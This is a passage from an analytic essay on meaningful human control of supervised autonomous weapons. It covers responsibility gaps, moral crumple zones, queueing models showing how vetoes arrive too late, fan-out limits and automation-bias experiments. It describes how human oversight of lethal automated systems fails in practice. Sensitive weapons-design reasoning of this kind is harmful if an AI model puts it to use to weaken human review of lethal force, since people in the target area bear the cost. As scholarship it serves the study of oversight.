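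When the operator is rushed, tracking also depends on the gun alone, and tracing usually leads to someone else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot locked into a system that prevents him from doing what he should to avoid a collision. He may be responsible if he could have checked the system before the flight and did not. An operator who could have learned beforehand that he would have only half a second to veto is in a similar position. But pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If nobody told the operator how short the veto window was, responsibility passes to whoever set it.

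Responsibility may also rest with nobody. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise. The programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business. The commanders accept this, but for lack of training they overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires someone who both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, and neither group includes such a person.

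Meeting these conditions is not enough to satisfy the argument from dignity. The reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that current robots fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. But a future gun that never mistook a shovel for a rifle might satisfy tracking even with the rushed operator at the panel, and a well-informed commander could satisfy tracing. The gun would then be under meaningful human control even though nobody had considered the man on the road. Tracing cannot make up for this, because a person can be responsible for a death without having made a decision about the victim, as a drunk driver is when she kills a pedestrian.

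### Miller's conditions for a supervised weapon

Miller wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one when they could add an override. He also prefers a weapon that needs approval wherever such a weapon would do the job. But he thinks that in some kinds of combat only a supervised weapon is adequate, and that it may then be acceptable. He assumes this more than he argues for it, and most of the work lies in his conditions:

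- The weapon is for use in a theatre of war, and not for law enforcement or for killing terrorists in lawless regions.
- A weapon that needs human approval could not do the job.
- Commanders decide together beforehand what the weapon may attack and whether to deploy it, and they share moral responsibility for those decisions.
- After the weapon selects a target, a delay gives people a chance to override it.
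- The operator can shut the weapon down or take manual control, and shutting it down leaves the force no worse off than if nobody had switched it on.

Miller then describes three situations in which such a weapon might operate. In the most favourable one, the people supervising can stop every attack, and they have "sufficient time and sufficient information" to make a reasonably reliable moral judgement about whether to do so. The attentive operator and the inattentive one both work under these conditions. Miller's condition guarantees an opportunity to judge, but whether anyone takes it depends on the duties the armed force attaches to the job and how seriously people take them.

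Another situation is a mass attack, such as a squadron of crewed aircraft attacking a warship at sea with no civilians nearby. Human operators could not defend the ship against so many attackers, but they can stop the automatic defence at any time, including just before it begins. Miller does not require them to judge each attacker separately. An operator who studies the formation, concludes that it is hostile and lets the defence start has made a real decision, and is responsible if the aircraft turn out to belong to an ally and he ought to have intervened. But because his decision is about the squadron as a whole, a frightened pilot who is turning back gets no separate consideration unless the operator happens to notice him.

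The hardest case is a single attacker with bystanders nearby, such as a suicide bomber about to set off a massively destructive bomb in a city. Miller holds that morality does require an informed judgement about this target, but that nobody has time to make one. The operator can press the button but cannot know whether to press it, like the rushed operator on the mountain road. Miller calls this an acute moral dilemma and says that using the weapon could be justified, depending on what is at stake.

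If using the weapon is justified, it is because of the lives in the city. The override adds almost nothing to that justification, and the same reasoning would support a weapon without an override, which Miller wants to prohibit. He could reply that an override still lets the operator shut down a weapon that malfunctions. That is a good reason to install one, but it concerns the machine's safety and doesn't mean that anyone has judged whether to attack the bomber.

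### How far Schwarz's doubts reach

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London is more pessimistic than Miller. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she describes three limits on human control:

- **Cognition.** She takes over Noel Sharkey's argument about hasty reasoning and automation bias.
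- **Knowledge.** An algorithm can use only what someone has turned into data, and it is harder to train one to recognise enmity or identity than chairs and cats. Even engineers may be unable to follow its calculations. Schwarz compares the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and investigators took years to find out why.
- **Time.** Like Heyns, she warns that machines may act too fast for anyone to intervene.

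She is ultimately "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a moral decision requires, but she allows that training and experience could overcome the cognitive limit.

The limit on time settles the case of the rushed operator but matters less in the others. A computer can select a target in a microsecond and the weapon can still wait a minute before firing, which is the sort of delay that Miller's conditions call for. Schwarz has a better point when she says that speed is the main attraction of these weapons, since armies will then be tempted to shorten the wait. But if they do, that is a reason to criticise those armies, not to reject a slow veto.

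How much the algorithm's opacity matters depends on what else the operator can see. The attentive operator does not know why the gun marked the man, but she hardly needs to, because she can see the rifle herself. If her screen showed only a name and a probability that software had worked out from telephone records, she would have nothing to check the machine's conclusion against, however much time she was given. Schwarz's objection is very strong in that case, but it is just as strong against a weapon that needs approval, so it gives no reason to prefer approval to a veto.

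The cognitive limit can affect even an attentive operator. If the system's red box around a man makes her more likely to see a rifle, her not using the veto depends less on him than she believes. Experiments are needed to measure how much less. Unless the bias is total, she can still catch some mistakes and spare some people, but she can't be sure through introspection which of her judgements are her own.

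### Who absorbs the blame

An operator who had a veto can be blamed for an attack even if they had no real chance to use it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which the public blamed the failures of automated systems on people who only partly controlled them. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

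One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The press still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

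A more recent case is closer to a supervised weapon. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat at the wheel. Video showed her glancing down just before the impact. News coverage soon focused on her, and the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled automatic braking software while its own system was driving. The standard safety features of the car, a Volvo, would probably have stopped it in time.

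The safety driver resembles the inattentive operator, so she may have deserved some of the blame. The rushed operator deserves much less, but an investigator who reads the gun's log without asking how long the veto window lasted will conclude that he could have stopped the killing and failed to. The override could then protect the manufacturer and the officers who chose the setting from blame, though it did nothing for the person killed. An unusable override may therefore be worse than none, because people may blame the operator and never notice that nobody was in control. If there were no override, they would at least ask who had sent out a weapon that nobody could stop.

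Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could learn that it had malfunctioned only from patients who complained of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish also writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and the accidents she analyses are civilian. A military court might treat the rushed operator more fairly than a newspaper would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a tribunal might find it hard to convict an operator who lacked them.

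### Whether the commander has already decided

Perhaps we should examine the commander who chose to activate the weapon rather than the operator. Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends the boldest version of this view. He argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control without any override, as long as the person who deploys it understands it and restricts it well. He adopts Welsh's distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and holds that only the policy loop matters for control.

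He imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar profile, engine noise and ground vibrations, and so cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, send it at night when farmers are indoors, and set it to switch off after an hour. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, her intention covers each one the weapon hits there. If it hits a bulldozer by mistake, she knowingly took that risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.

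Wood also thinks tracking is too strict a condition. A thermostat is under its owner's control even though it cannot respond to the owner's moral reasons, such as a sick visitor's need for warmth. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon that ignores important moral considerations can still be under human control if it follows the intentions of the person who deploys it.

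Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) distinguish three functions of human control, which should prevent breaches of the laws of war, make somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. Wood's commander serves accountability well if she is competent, but competence here demands a lot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its supervisors are trained. They doubt that requiring commanders to assess all this is enough to make them able to do so today. Better training could narrow the gap, and where a commander does understand the weapon, the operator does not need to be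 the person who answers for it.

Whether the commander has judged the people who die depends on what she knew about them. Suppose one tank crew in the grid square has stopped to pull an injured farmer out of a ditch. The commander might have spared them if she had known, but she has already decided, and the weapon will attack. She has judged a type of vehicle, a place and an hour. Miller's example of the other extreme is the mission to kill or capture Osama bin Laden, who had already been chosen as the target, so the people on the mission only had to identify him. A commander who sends a weapon after one named man may have thought about him much longer than an operator could in a minute. Most attacks fall between these extremes. A commander who has watched six men at an outpost all afternoon and orders an attack for that evening has judged those men to some extent, though she cannot know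 what they will be doing when the weapon strikes.

Wood's comparisons with older weapons are hard for defenders of the dignity argument to dismiss. If commanders may fire an artillery barrage at a map square, it is not obvious why a supervised weapon that attacks the same square should need a separate judgement about each person in it. The best answer is probably that the supervised weapon may let someone look at those people before they die, which an artillery crew can seldom do, and that it is wrong not to look when one can.

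Wood contrasts weapons that extend a person's will with systems to which people hand over their will, and his main example of the latter is software that recommends targets. He argues that people who defer to such software are no longer making moral choices, even if they formally decide on every strike. An attentive operator could see the farmer in the ditch, but an inattentive one defers to the weapon in the same way. Assigning an inattentive operator to a weapon whose commander has thought carefully about its use adds no judgement, and may reduce it if commanders take less care because they believe somebody is watching the screen.

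## How much time and attention an override needs

An operator with a veto has to do four things before the veto window closes. She must notice that the weapon has picked a target, understand what the target is, decide whether to stop the attack, and get the command to the weapon. Her veto is usable only if

veto window > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the command

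Suppose the gun on the mountain road waits 60 seconds after it marks someone. In this invented example, the operator takes 4 seconds to notice the mark, 16 to point a camera at the man and see what he is carrying, 8 to decide, and 2 to press the button and send the command by radio. That adds up to 30 seconds, which leaves 30 to spare. But if she is typing a message and doesn't notice the mark until 35 seconds after it appears, her command arrives a second too late. If the gun waited only 30 seconds, she could never look away from the screen.

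Giving the command usually takes the least time and attention. In *Fan-out*, a study of people directing several simulated robots, Olsen and Wood divide the time spent on each robot into choosing which one needs attention, getting back into its situation, working out what to do, and giving the order. In their experience, giving the order took little of that time. Getting back into the situation matters more for an operator with several guns, because each time she switches she has to learn a new stretch of road before she can judge the man on it.

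### Why a half-idle operator is often late

Thirty spare seconds is comfortable if there is only one man on the screen. If the gun marks several people, the time left to override an attack on the later ones runs down while the operator deals with the earlier ones. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this delay matters.

Suppose that one operator reviews every attack, that a review takes 30 seconds on average, and that the gun marks one person a minute on average, at random moments. The operator is busy only half the time. In the simplest queueing model, the chance that she finishes a review more than t minutes after the gun marked the person is

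e^(−(μ − λ)t)

where μ is the number of reviews she can complete in a minute, λ is the number of people the gun marks in a minute, and e is about 2.718. Here μ is 2, λ is 1 and t is 1, so the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%. More than a third of her reviews end after the gun has fired.

Some reviews would be late even without a queue. Review times vary in this model, and about 14% of reviews last more than a minute by themselves. The other late ones are late because people wait behind each other, and this gets worse quickly as the gun marks more people:

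| People marked per minute | Operator busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 40 seconds | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 1 minute | 37% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes | 61% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes | 82% |

An operator can finish many reviews too late without looking overworked. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this model, an operator who is busy 70% of the time already finishes about 55% of her reviews too late, so an armed force that used 70% as its limit would protect her performance without protecting the people on the road.

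The 37% depends on several assumptions. The gun marks people independently of each other and at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and a few are very long. The operator reviews people in the order the gun marked them and finishes every review, even if the gun has already fired.

The exponential distribution is the least realistic of these. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses it to model remote supervisors of self-driving cars, but acknowledges that it can produce unrealistic cases because helping a car rarely takes no time at all. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the share of late reviews would fall from 37% to about 18%. Keeping the exponential review times but adding a second operator to share the queue would reduce it to about 15%.

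The most dangerous assumption is that arrivals are random, because an enemy who wants to overwhelm a defence will arrive all at once. If the gun marks six people in the same second and each review takes 30 seconds, the operator can review at most two before the gun fires. Average workloads don't show these surges. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would need between 8.5% and 31% of one person's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can come at once or how long they might wait.

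The model also treats the length of a review as set by the job, although the operator partly chooses it. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models operators who choose how closely to examine each task. Closer examination takes longer, and their speed also varies with their mental state. An operator who falls behind can catch up by looking less carefully. Her reviews would then be on time and the queueing figures would improve, but the people on the road would be worse off.

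### The same backlog under approval and under a veto

If the gun needs the operator's approval to fire, a backlog delays attacks. When one person is marked each minute, a decision takes a minute on average, and 37% take longer. The gun attacks no one without a review, but a real attacker may get through during the delay. If the operator has only a veto, a backlog leads to unreviewed attacks, because the gun fires after 60 seconds whether or not she has finished. It would attack about 22 of the 60 people marked in an hour before she finished reviewing them.

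She could review more people in time if she stopped reviewing those the gun has already attacked. Analysts have studied queues like this for decades because military targets often do not wait. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (2005), an Australian defence report, gives the example of ships, aircraft or missiles that escape if defenders do not intercept them before they cross a zone. *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service* (Barrer, 1957) distinguishes customers who are lost only if service has not begun by the deadline from those who are lost unless it is finished by then. People awaiting review are in the second group, because an unfinished review cannot stop an attack. If the operator drops each review when the gun fires, the unreviewed share falls from 37% to about 23%, or 14 people an hour.

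In the Australian example, a person who leaves the queue before the operator gets to them escapes, but under a veto the gun attacks that person.

Operators may also not know how long they have to intervene in each case. In *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky consider arrivals with unknown deadlines that might be threats or might need help. An operator who doesn't know the deadlines cannot reliably put the most urgent case first.

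The two kinds of backlog also put different pressure on commanders. When attacks need an operator's approval, a slow operator holds up attacks the commander wants, which gives the commander a reason to add staff or tell her to hurry. When she can only veto attacks, they happen on time however far behind she is, and the backlog may go unnoticed unless someone compares the times of her reviews with the times of the shots.

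### The chance that a veto works

Finishing in time is only one of the things that must go right. Suppose the gun has marked a man with a shovel. The operator must review him in time, she must see that it is a shovel, and her command must reach the gun. If the chances are 0.63, 0.7 and 0.9, then the chance that she saves him is

0.63 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40

The 0.63 comes from the queue, and the other two figures are invented. None of the three steps looks hopeless on its own, but the chance that all three succeed is less than half.

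The same operator, with the same camera and radio link, would do better if the gun needed her approval to fire. It would then shoot the man only if she missed the shovel and her approval got through, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. He would survive 73% of the time instead of 40%, because the gun would no longer fire when her decision was late or the link was dead. But one in ten justified attacks would never happen, and many others would be late.

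Multiplying the three chances assumes that they are independent, which they probably are not. A mass attack can lower all three at once, because it can slow the operator down, make her miss more and come with jamming. Suppose the chances are 0.86, 0.85 and 0.98 in quiet periods, and 0.40, 0.55 and 0.82 in busy ones. If the gun's errors divide equally between the two, the averages are still 0.63, 0.7 and 0.9, but a veto works 72% of the time in quiet periods and 18% in busy ones, or about 45% overall. Multiplying the averages gives 40%, which is slightly too low overall and far too high for busy periods. If four out of five errors happen in busy periods, which seems more likely, the overall figure drops to 29%.

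Independence can also fail in the other direction. If the operator meets her deadlines by only glancing at each person, the reviews she finishes in time are the ones most likely to miss a shovel. A designer who measured her punctuality in one test and her accuracy in a separate, unhurried test would overestimate how often she stops a mistaken attack. Multiplying the figures gives an exact result only if each is measured under the same conditions, in cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

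### How many weapons one person can supervise

The economic attraction of autonomy is that one person can look after many machines. Robotics researchers estimate how many with a number called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the share of a person's time that each robot demands. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

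Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. While one robot runs alone, the person can attend to others, so the number of robots one person can manage is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one for the robot that is running alone.

For a supervised gun, neglect time can be the time from the end of one review until the gun marks another person. Suppose each gun marks someone every ten minutes and a review takes half a minute. Neglect time is then 9.5 minutes, and fan-out is 9.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or 20 guns. But 20 guns would take up all of the operator's time, and if people were marked at random times and she finished every review, her backlog would keep growing. Ten guns, half the fan-out, would together mark one person a minute, the case in which 37% of her reviews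 are late.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waiting time includes time in the queue and the time before the operator notices that a machine needs attention. With ten guns, the average wait in the queue is 30 seconds, so the corrected fan-out is 9.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) + 1, or about ten. If the operator also takes an extra 30 seconds on average to notice that a gun has marked someone, the fan-out falls to about seven.

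To measure this correction, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated of four versions, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by 36% in that version and by up to 67% in the others. Across all versions, the time lost because operators did not realise that a drone needed them averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queuing for the operator's attention.

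Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Much of the lost time involved drones that needed a new route or were circling to no purpose, so the 36% does not measure missed vetoes. It does suggest that operators would still lose a lot of time if they had less to do with each weapon, because they would still have to notice when they were needed. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings later found, in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, that a simulation predicted such systems better when it assumed that busier operators took longer to attend to vehicles.

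Olsen and Wood measured neglect time as how long their simulated robots could run alone. They found that this overestimated how long people actually left the robots, partly because people did not trust them and partly because people anticipated problems and stepped in early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It found that the two most common older models both overestimate fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below the robot's potential as the operator's estimate gets worse. With weapons, the dangerous mistake is too much trust, because an operator who overestimates a weapon will leave it alone for longer and appear able to manage more weapons.

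*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, by contrast, found that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. That maximum depends on how much the times vary and on the order in which the person attends to the robots. The paper's example is a team of robots surveying an area, where a robot that waits mostly loses time. A gun under a veto fires unless the operator stops it in time, so ordering the reviews for efficiency can do harm. An operator who took the easy cases first would complete more reviews, but she would leave the people who were hardest to identify until the time to veto had run out.

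### The human share of an outcome

Fan-out counts machines and says nothing about how much the person's supervision changes what they do. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that. They are engineers at Tel Aviv University, and they use autonomous weapons as their main example. In that example the human share of an outcome is

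H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final outcome for an object, either attack or no attack. Y is the machine's classification of the object as a target or not. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated by multiplying the probability p of each possible result by −log₂ p and adding the products. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has one bit. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will attack, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The model attributes this remaining uncertainty to the human. A human share of zero means that the machine's classification fully determines the outcome, and a share of one means that the outcome is independent of it.

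Suppose 100 people pass the gun. It marks 50 of them as targets, and the operator vetoes 5 of the attacks and allows the other 45.

- Anyone on the road has a 45% chance of being attacked, so H(Z) is 0.993 bits.
- An unmarked person is certainly safe, so the uncertainty is zero. A marked person has a 90% chance of being attacked, which is an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. Half the people are marked, so H(Z|Y) is half of 0.469, or 0.234.
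- The operator's share is 0.234 ÷ 0.993, or about 24%.

In Douer and Meyer's own example, the operator can stop attacks the machine proposes and order attacks it has rejected. They assume that she is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has a separate source of information, such as a camera where the machine uses radar. Sensitivity is how well the human or the machine can tell targets from other things. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human share drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the human share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate and between 60% and 80% when both are poor.

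The operator's share falls because a rational person defers to a better machine. Every improvement in the gun's ability to tell rifles from shovels therefore leaves its operator with less to contribute, which is a problem for anyone who wants weapons to be both accurate and under human judgement. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

However, they found that the human share rises if the operator and the designers put very different values on the possible mistakes. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10% when the operator and designers agreed, and between 40% and 50% when they disagreed strongly. This matters for the argument about dignity because an operator who minded killing the wrong person much more than the designers did would still affect the outcomes, even if the machine was far more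 sensitive than she was.

Douer and Meyer also report that approval and a veto can give the same human share. This is because they assume the operator always decides in time, so the only difference is whether she must press a button to start the attack or to stop it. They acknowledge that their model ignores time, but delays could change the operator's share in the queue example. If two of the five vetoes on the mountain road came too late, her share would fall from 24% to 16%. If the gun needed her approval, the same delays would postpone some attacks but leave her share at 24%.

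### What the calculations leave out

The ResQu share depends on how often the outcome differs from the machine's classification, not on how much anyone thought about it. An operator who tossed a coin over each of the 50 marked people would have a share of about 62%, well above the 24% of the operator who vetoed five attacks for good reasons. An operator who studied all 50, found that every one was a fighter, and let the attacks go ahead would have a share of zero, as would one who was asleep. Douer and Meyer distinguish the causal responsibility they measure from moral responsibility, and they assume a rational operator, which rules out the coin toss. They report that a first test found the model could predict the share real users take, but this does not make the share a measure of moral responsibility.

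The model accounts for mercy even less well, because the weapon example divides the world into targets, which the operator should attack, and everything else. George Orwell's half-dressed soldier was a lawful target, so the model would record the decision to spare him as a missed target, just as if Orwell had failed to see him. A smaller reward for hitting targets would make the operator readier to spare all of them, whereas Orwell spared this man because of something he saw in him. Multiplying the chances also leaves out mercy, since it covers only errors that a review might reveal, and a gun that selected a man like this would have made no error.

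Half a second is too little time for the rushed operator to make a judgement, but giving him longer wouldn't prove that he had made one. A short review can still be thoughtful. An operator who has watched the same man from the next hill all afternoon may need only two seconds to decide when the gun marks him as a target.

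## Experiments on people who supervise machines

An operator with plenty of time can still let a mistaken attack go ahead, either because she doesn't notice the mistake or because she defers to the machine despite her doubts. She can also stop an attack that the machine was right to make. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. If trainers teach the operator of the gun on the mountain road to distrust it, she will probably stop more attacks on men with shovels, but also more on men with rifles. Researchers have studied all three failures, mostly with students and volunteers in simulations.

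### Approval and veto compared

Only a few experiments directly compare requiring a person's approval, called management by consent, with giving the person a veto, called management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people run up to four simulated drones by hand, by consent or by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, management by consent gave the best performance and the best grasp of what was happening, but a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also think both studies are hard to interpret, because neither separated automated flying from automated navigation and mission management.

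Their own experiment used the same four-drone simulation as their measurements of waiting times, and it kept the automation of flying and navigating constant. In three versions the operator fired every weapon, and in the fourth she could only veto the system's shots. The 12 operators were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, and each received 90 to 120 minutes of training.

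The most relevant test came when operators were sent a chat message that a target was no longer to be attacked. An operator who missed or forgot the message could let a drone destroy the target. Each operator had about five chances to make this mistake over two half-hour sessions, or about 60 chances across all operators, and the drones destroyed eight of these targets.

Operators with a veto made more of these mistakes than operators who had a similar timeline on their screens but fired the weapons themselves. Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence of automation bias. But the difference was not statistically significant, and with three people in each version, only an enormous difference would have been. Operators who worked from a table of text and fired every weapon themselves also made more mistakes than those who fired using the timeline. The computer wasn't firing for them, so relying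 on it to fire correctly cannot explain their mistakes.

Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight mistakes happened in the busier session, in which operators faced 13 unexpected events instead of seven. On a score that rewarded correct attacks and penalised mistakes, the operators with a veto did about as well as those who fired by hand. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that a veto is safer or more dangerous than approval when the operator has time to use it.

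Some operators were overwhelmed in the busy session. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, took nearly five minutes to notice that one had stopped following its plan, missed six targets and sent a drone through a defended area. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that overloaded operators do better if they concentrate on fewer drones for a while. This is sensible only if a neglected drone waits for orders, because a drone that attacks unless vetoed will go on attacking while the operator attends to others.

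### Losing track while the machine works

People can miss a machine's mistakes because they have stopped following what it is doing. Endsley and Kiris, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working things out for themselves to passively taking in the system's conclusions.

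An operator with only a veto spends most of her time in this passive state. If designers measure how long she takes to understand a target while she is steering the camera herself, they will probably underestimate how long she would take after an hour of watching. A veto window based on that measurement would be too short. However, Endsley and Kiris studied navigation, so designers cannot use their result to calculate how many seconds to add for a gun.

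Giving the operator part of the work might keep her attentive. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of arrangements between manual and fully automatic control for this purpose. Related work in a simulated control task had reported better performance and safety, both in normal operation and after failures. But a supervised weapon that has to wait for its operator to do her part loses some of the speed that made the armed force want it.

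The results from the four-drone simulation do not fit this account neatly. Operators with a veto were slightly better than the others at answering questions about what was happening at that moment, apparently because they had fewer tasks and more time to look at their screens. The difference was marginally significant, and they were no better at predicting what would happen next. They also had to replan routes and answer messages, which may have kept them more alert than a guard whose gun flags one man an hour.

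An operator can also understand the situation in general and miss the one fact that should stop an attack. They might know where all four drones are and what each will do next, but not remember that one target came off the list ten minutes ago.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Researchers designing a control system for the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile tested whether a computer's advice could mislead people who had the information to correct it. Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia chose which missile in flight to redirect to an urgent new target. After about an hour and a half of training, each student made two such choices from a printed table, once with the computer's three best options marked and ranked and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top-ranked option was wrong because its formula could not take into account intelligence information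 that the students had.

The computer's advice made the students faster but had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. They chose the wrong missile significantly more often when the computer recommended it than when the computer was right. They didn't take longer in those cases, which suggests that few of them stopped to weigh the intelligence against the recommendation. They may have overlooked the intelligence, or seen it and assumed that the computer knew better. The experiment does not show which, and the difference matters because a clearer display might help with the first problem but probably not the second.

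The researchers left recommendations out of their next prototype. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had found a similar problem among pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than those without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids that took over different amounts of a supervisory task. People with an aid did better than people working manually, both on the main task and on a secondary one. An aid that makes people perform worse when it fails can therefore still be worth having if it seldom fails. In a factory, people may accept a few terrible errors in return for better average performance, but they may not accept them from a weapon, so the kind of errors that remain also matters when people supervise weapons.

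In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues used a simulated missile strike planner to test whether people rely more on automation under time pressure. Participants used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. People who ask a computer for help more often don't necessarily believe everything it recommends. Participants could also choose when to ask, whereas the operator of a supervised weapon sees the machine's choice of target whether she wants to or not.

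### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people defer to machines in decisions about killing. It reports two experiments in which a robot advised people about drone strikes, the first with 135 undergraduates and the second with 423 online participants in the United States.

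In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

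The robot disagreed with participants in half the trials, regardless of whether they were right. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs, but not that its advice was random. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they could not check how good the advice was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
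| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The loss of accuracy over the whole task was smaller than the table may suggest, because the robot disagreed in only half the trials and participants almost never changed their answers when it agreed. The overall loss would have been roughly half as large, or about 9 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second.

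The robot told these participants that it disagreed, so they knew there were two opinions when they gave up their own. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers were on average 49% confident before the robot spoke and 48% confident afterwards. They had let the robot break a tie more than they had been persuaded that it was right. Those who kept their answers had started out about 66% confident.

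The participants may not have been irrational to defer to the robot. Someone who is only half sure of what she saw and thinks the robot is good at the task ought to take its advice. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to think the robot competent without any evidence of how well it did. A trained operator would usually know something about her weapon's record, so she might defer less to a bad machine and more to a good one.

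Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the pictures hard to remember and gave participants nothing further to look at, whereas the operator with a camera on the mountain road could zoom in. The experiments are therefore closer to the situation of a supervisor who sees only a brief image or a symbol on a map than to that of one who can check the target for herself. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

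The robot could more easily persuade participants to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse, although the instructions said that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. This is mildly encouraging for overrides, because a supervised weapon always proposes an attack, and people may resist a mistaken suggestion to kill more than a mistaken suggestion to hold fire. But in these experiments the missile launched only if the participant chose to fire. It is uncertain whether people would be as reluctant if the missile were going to launch unless they stopped it.

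### Who takes the machine's advice

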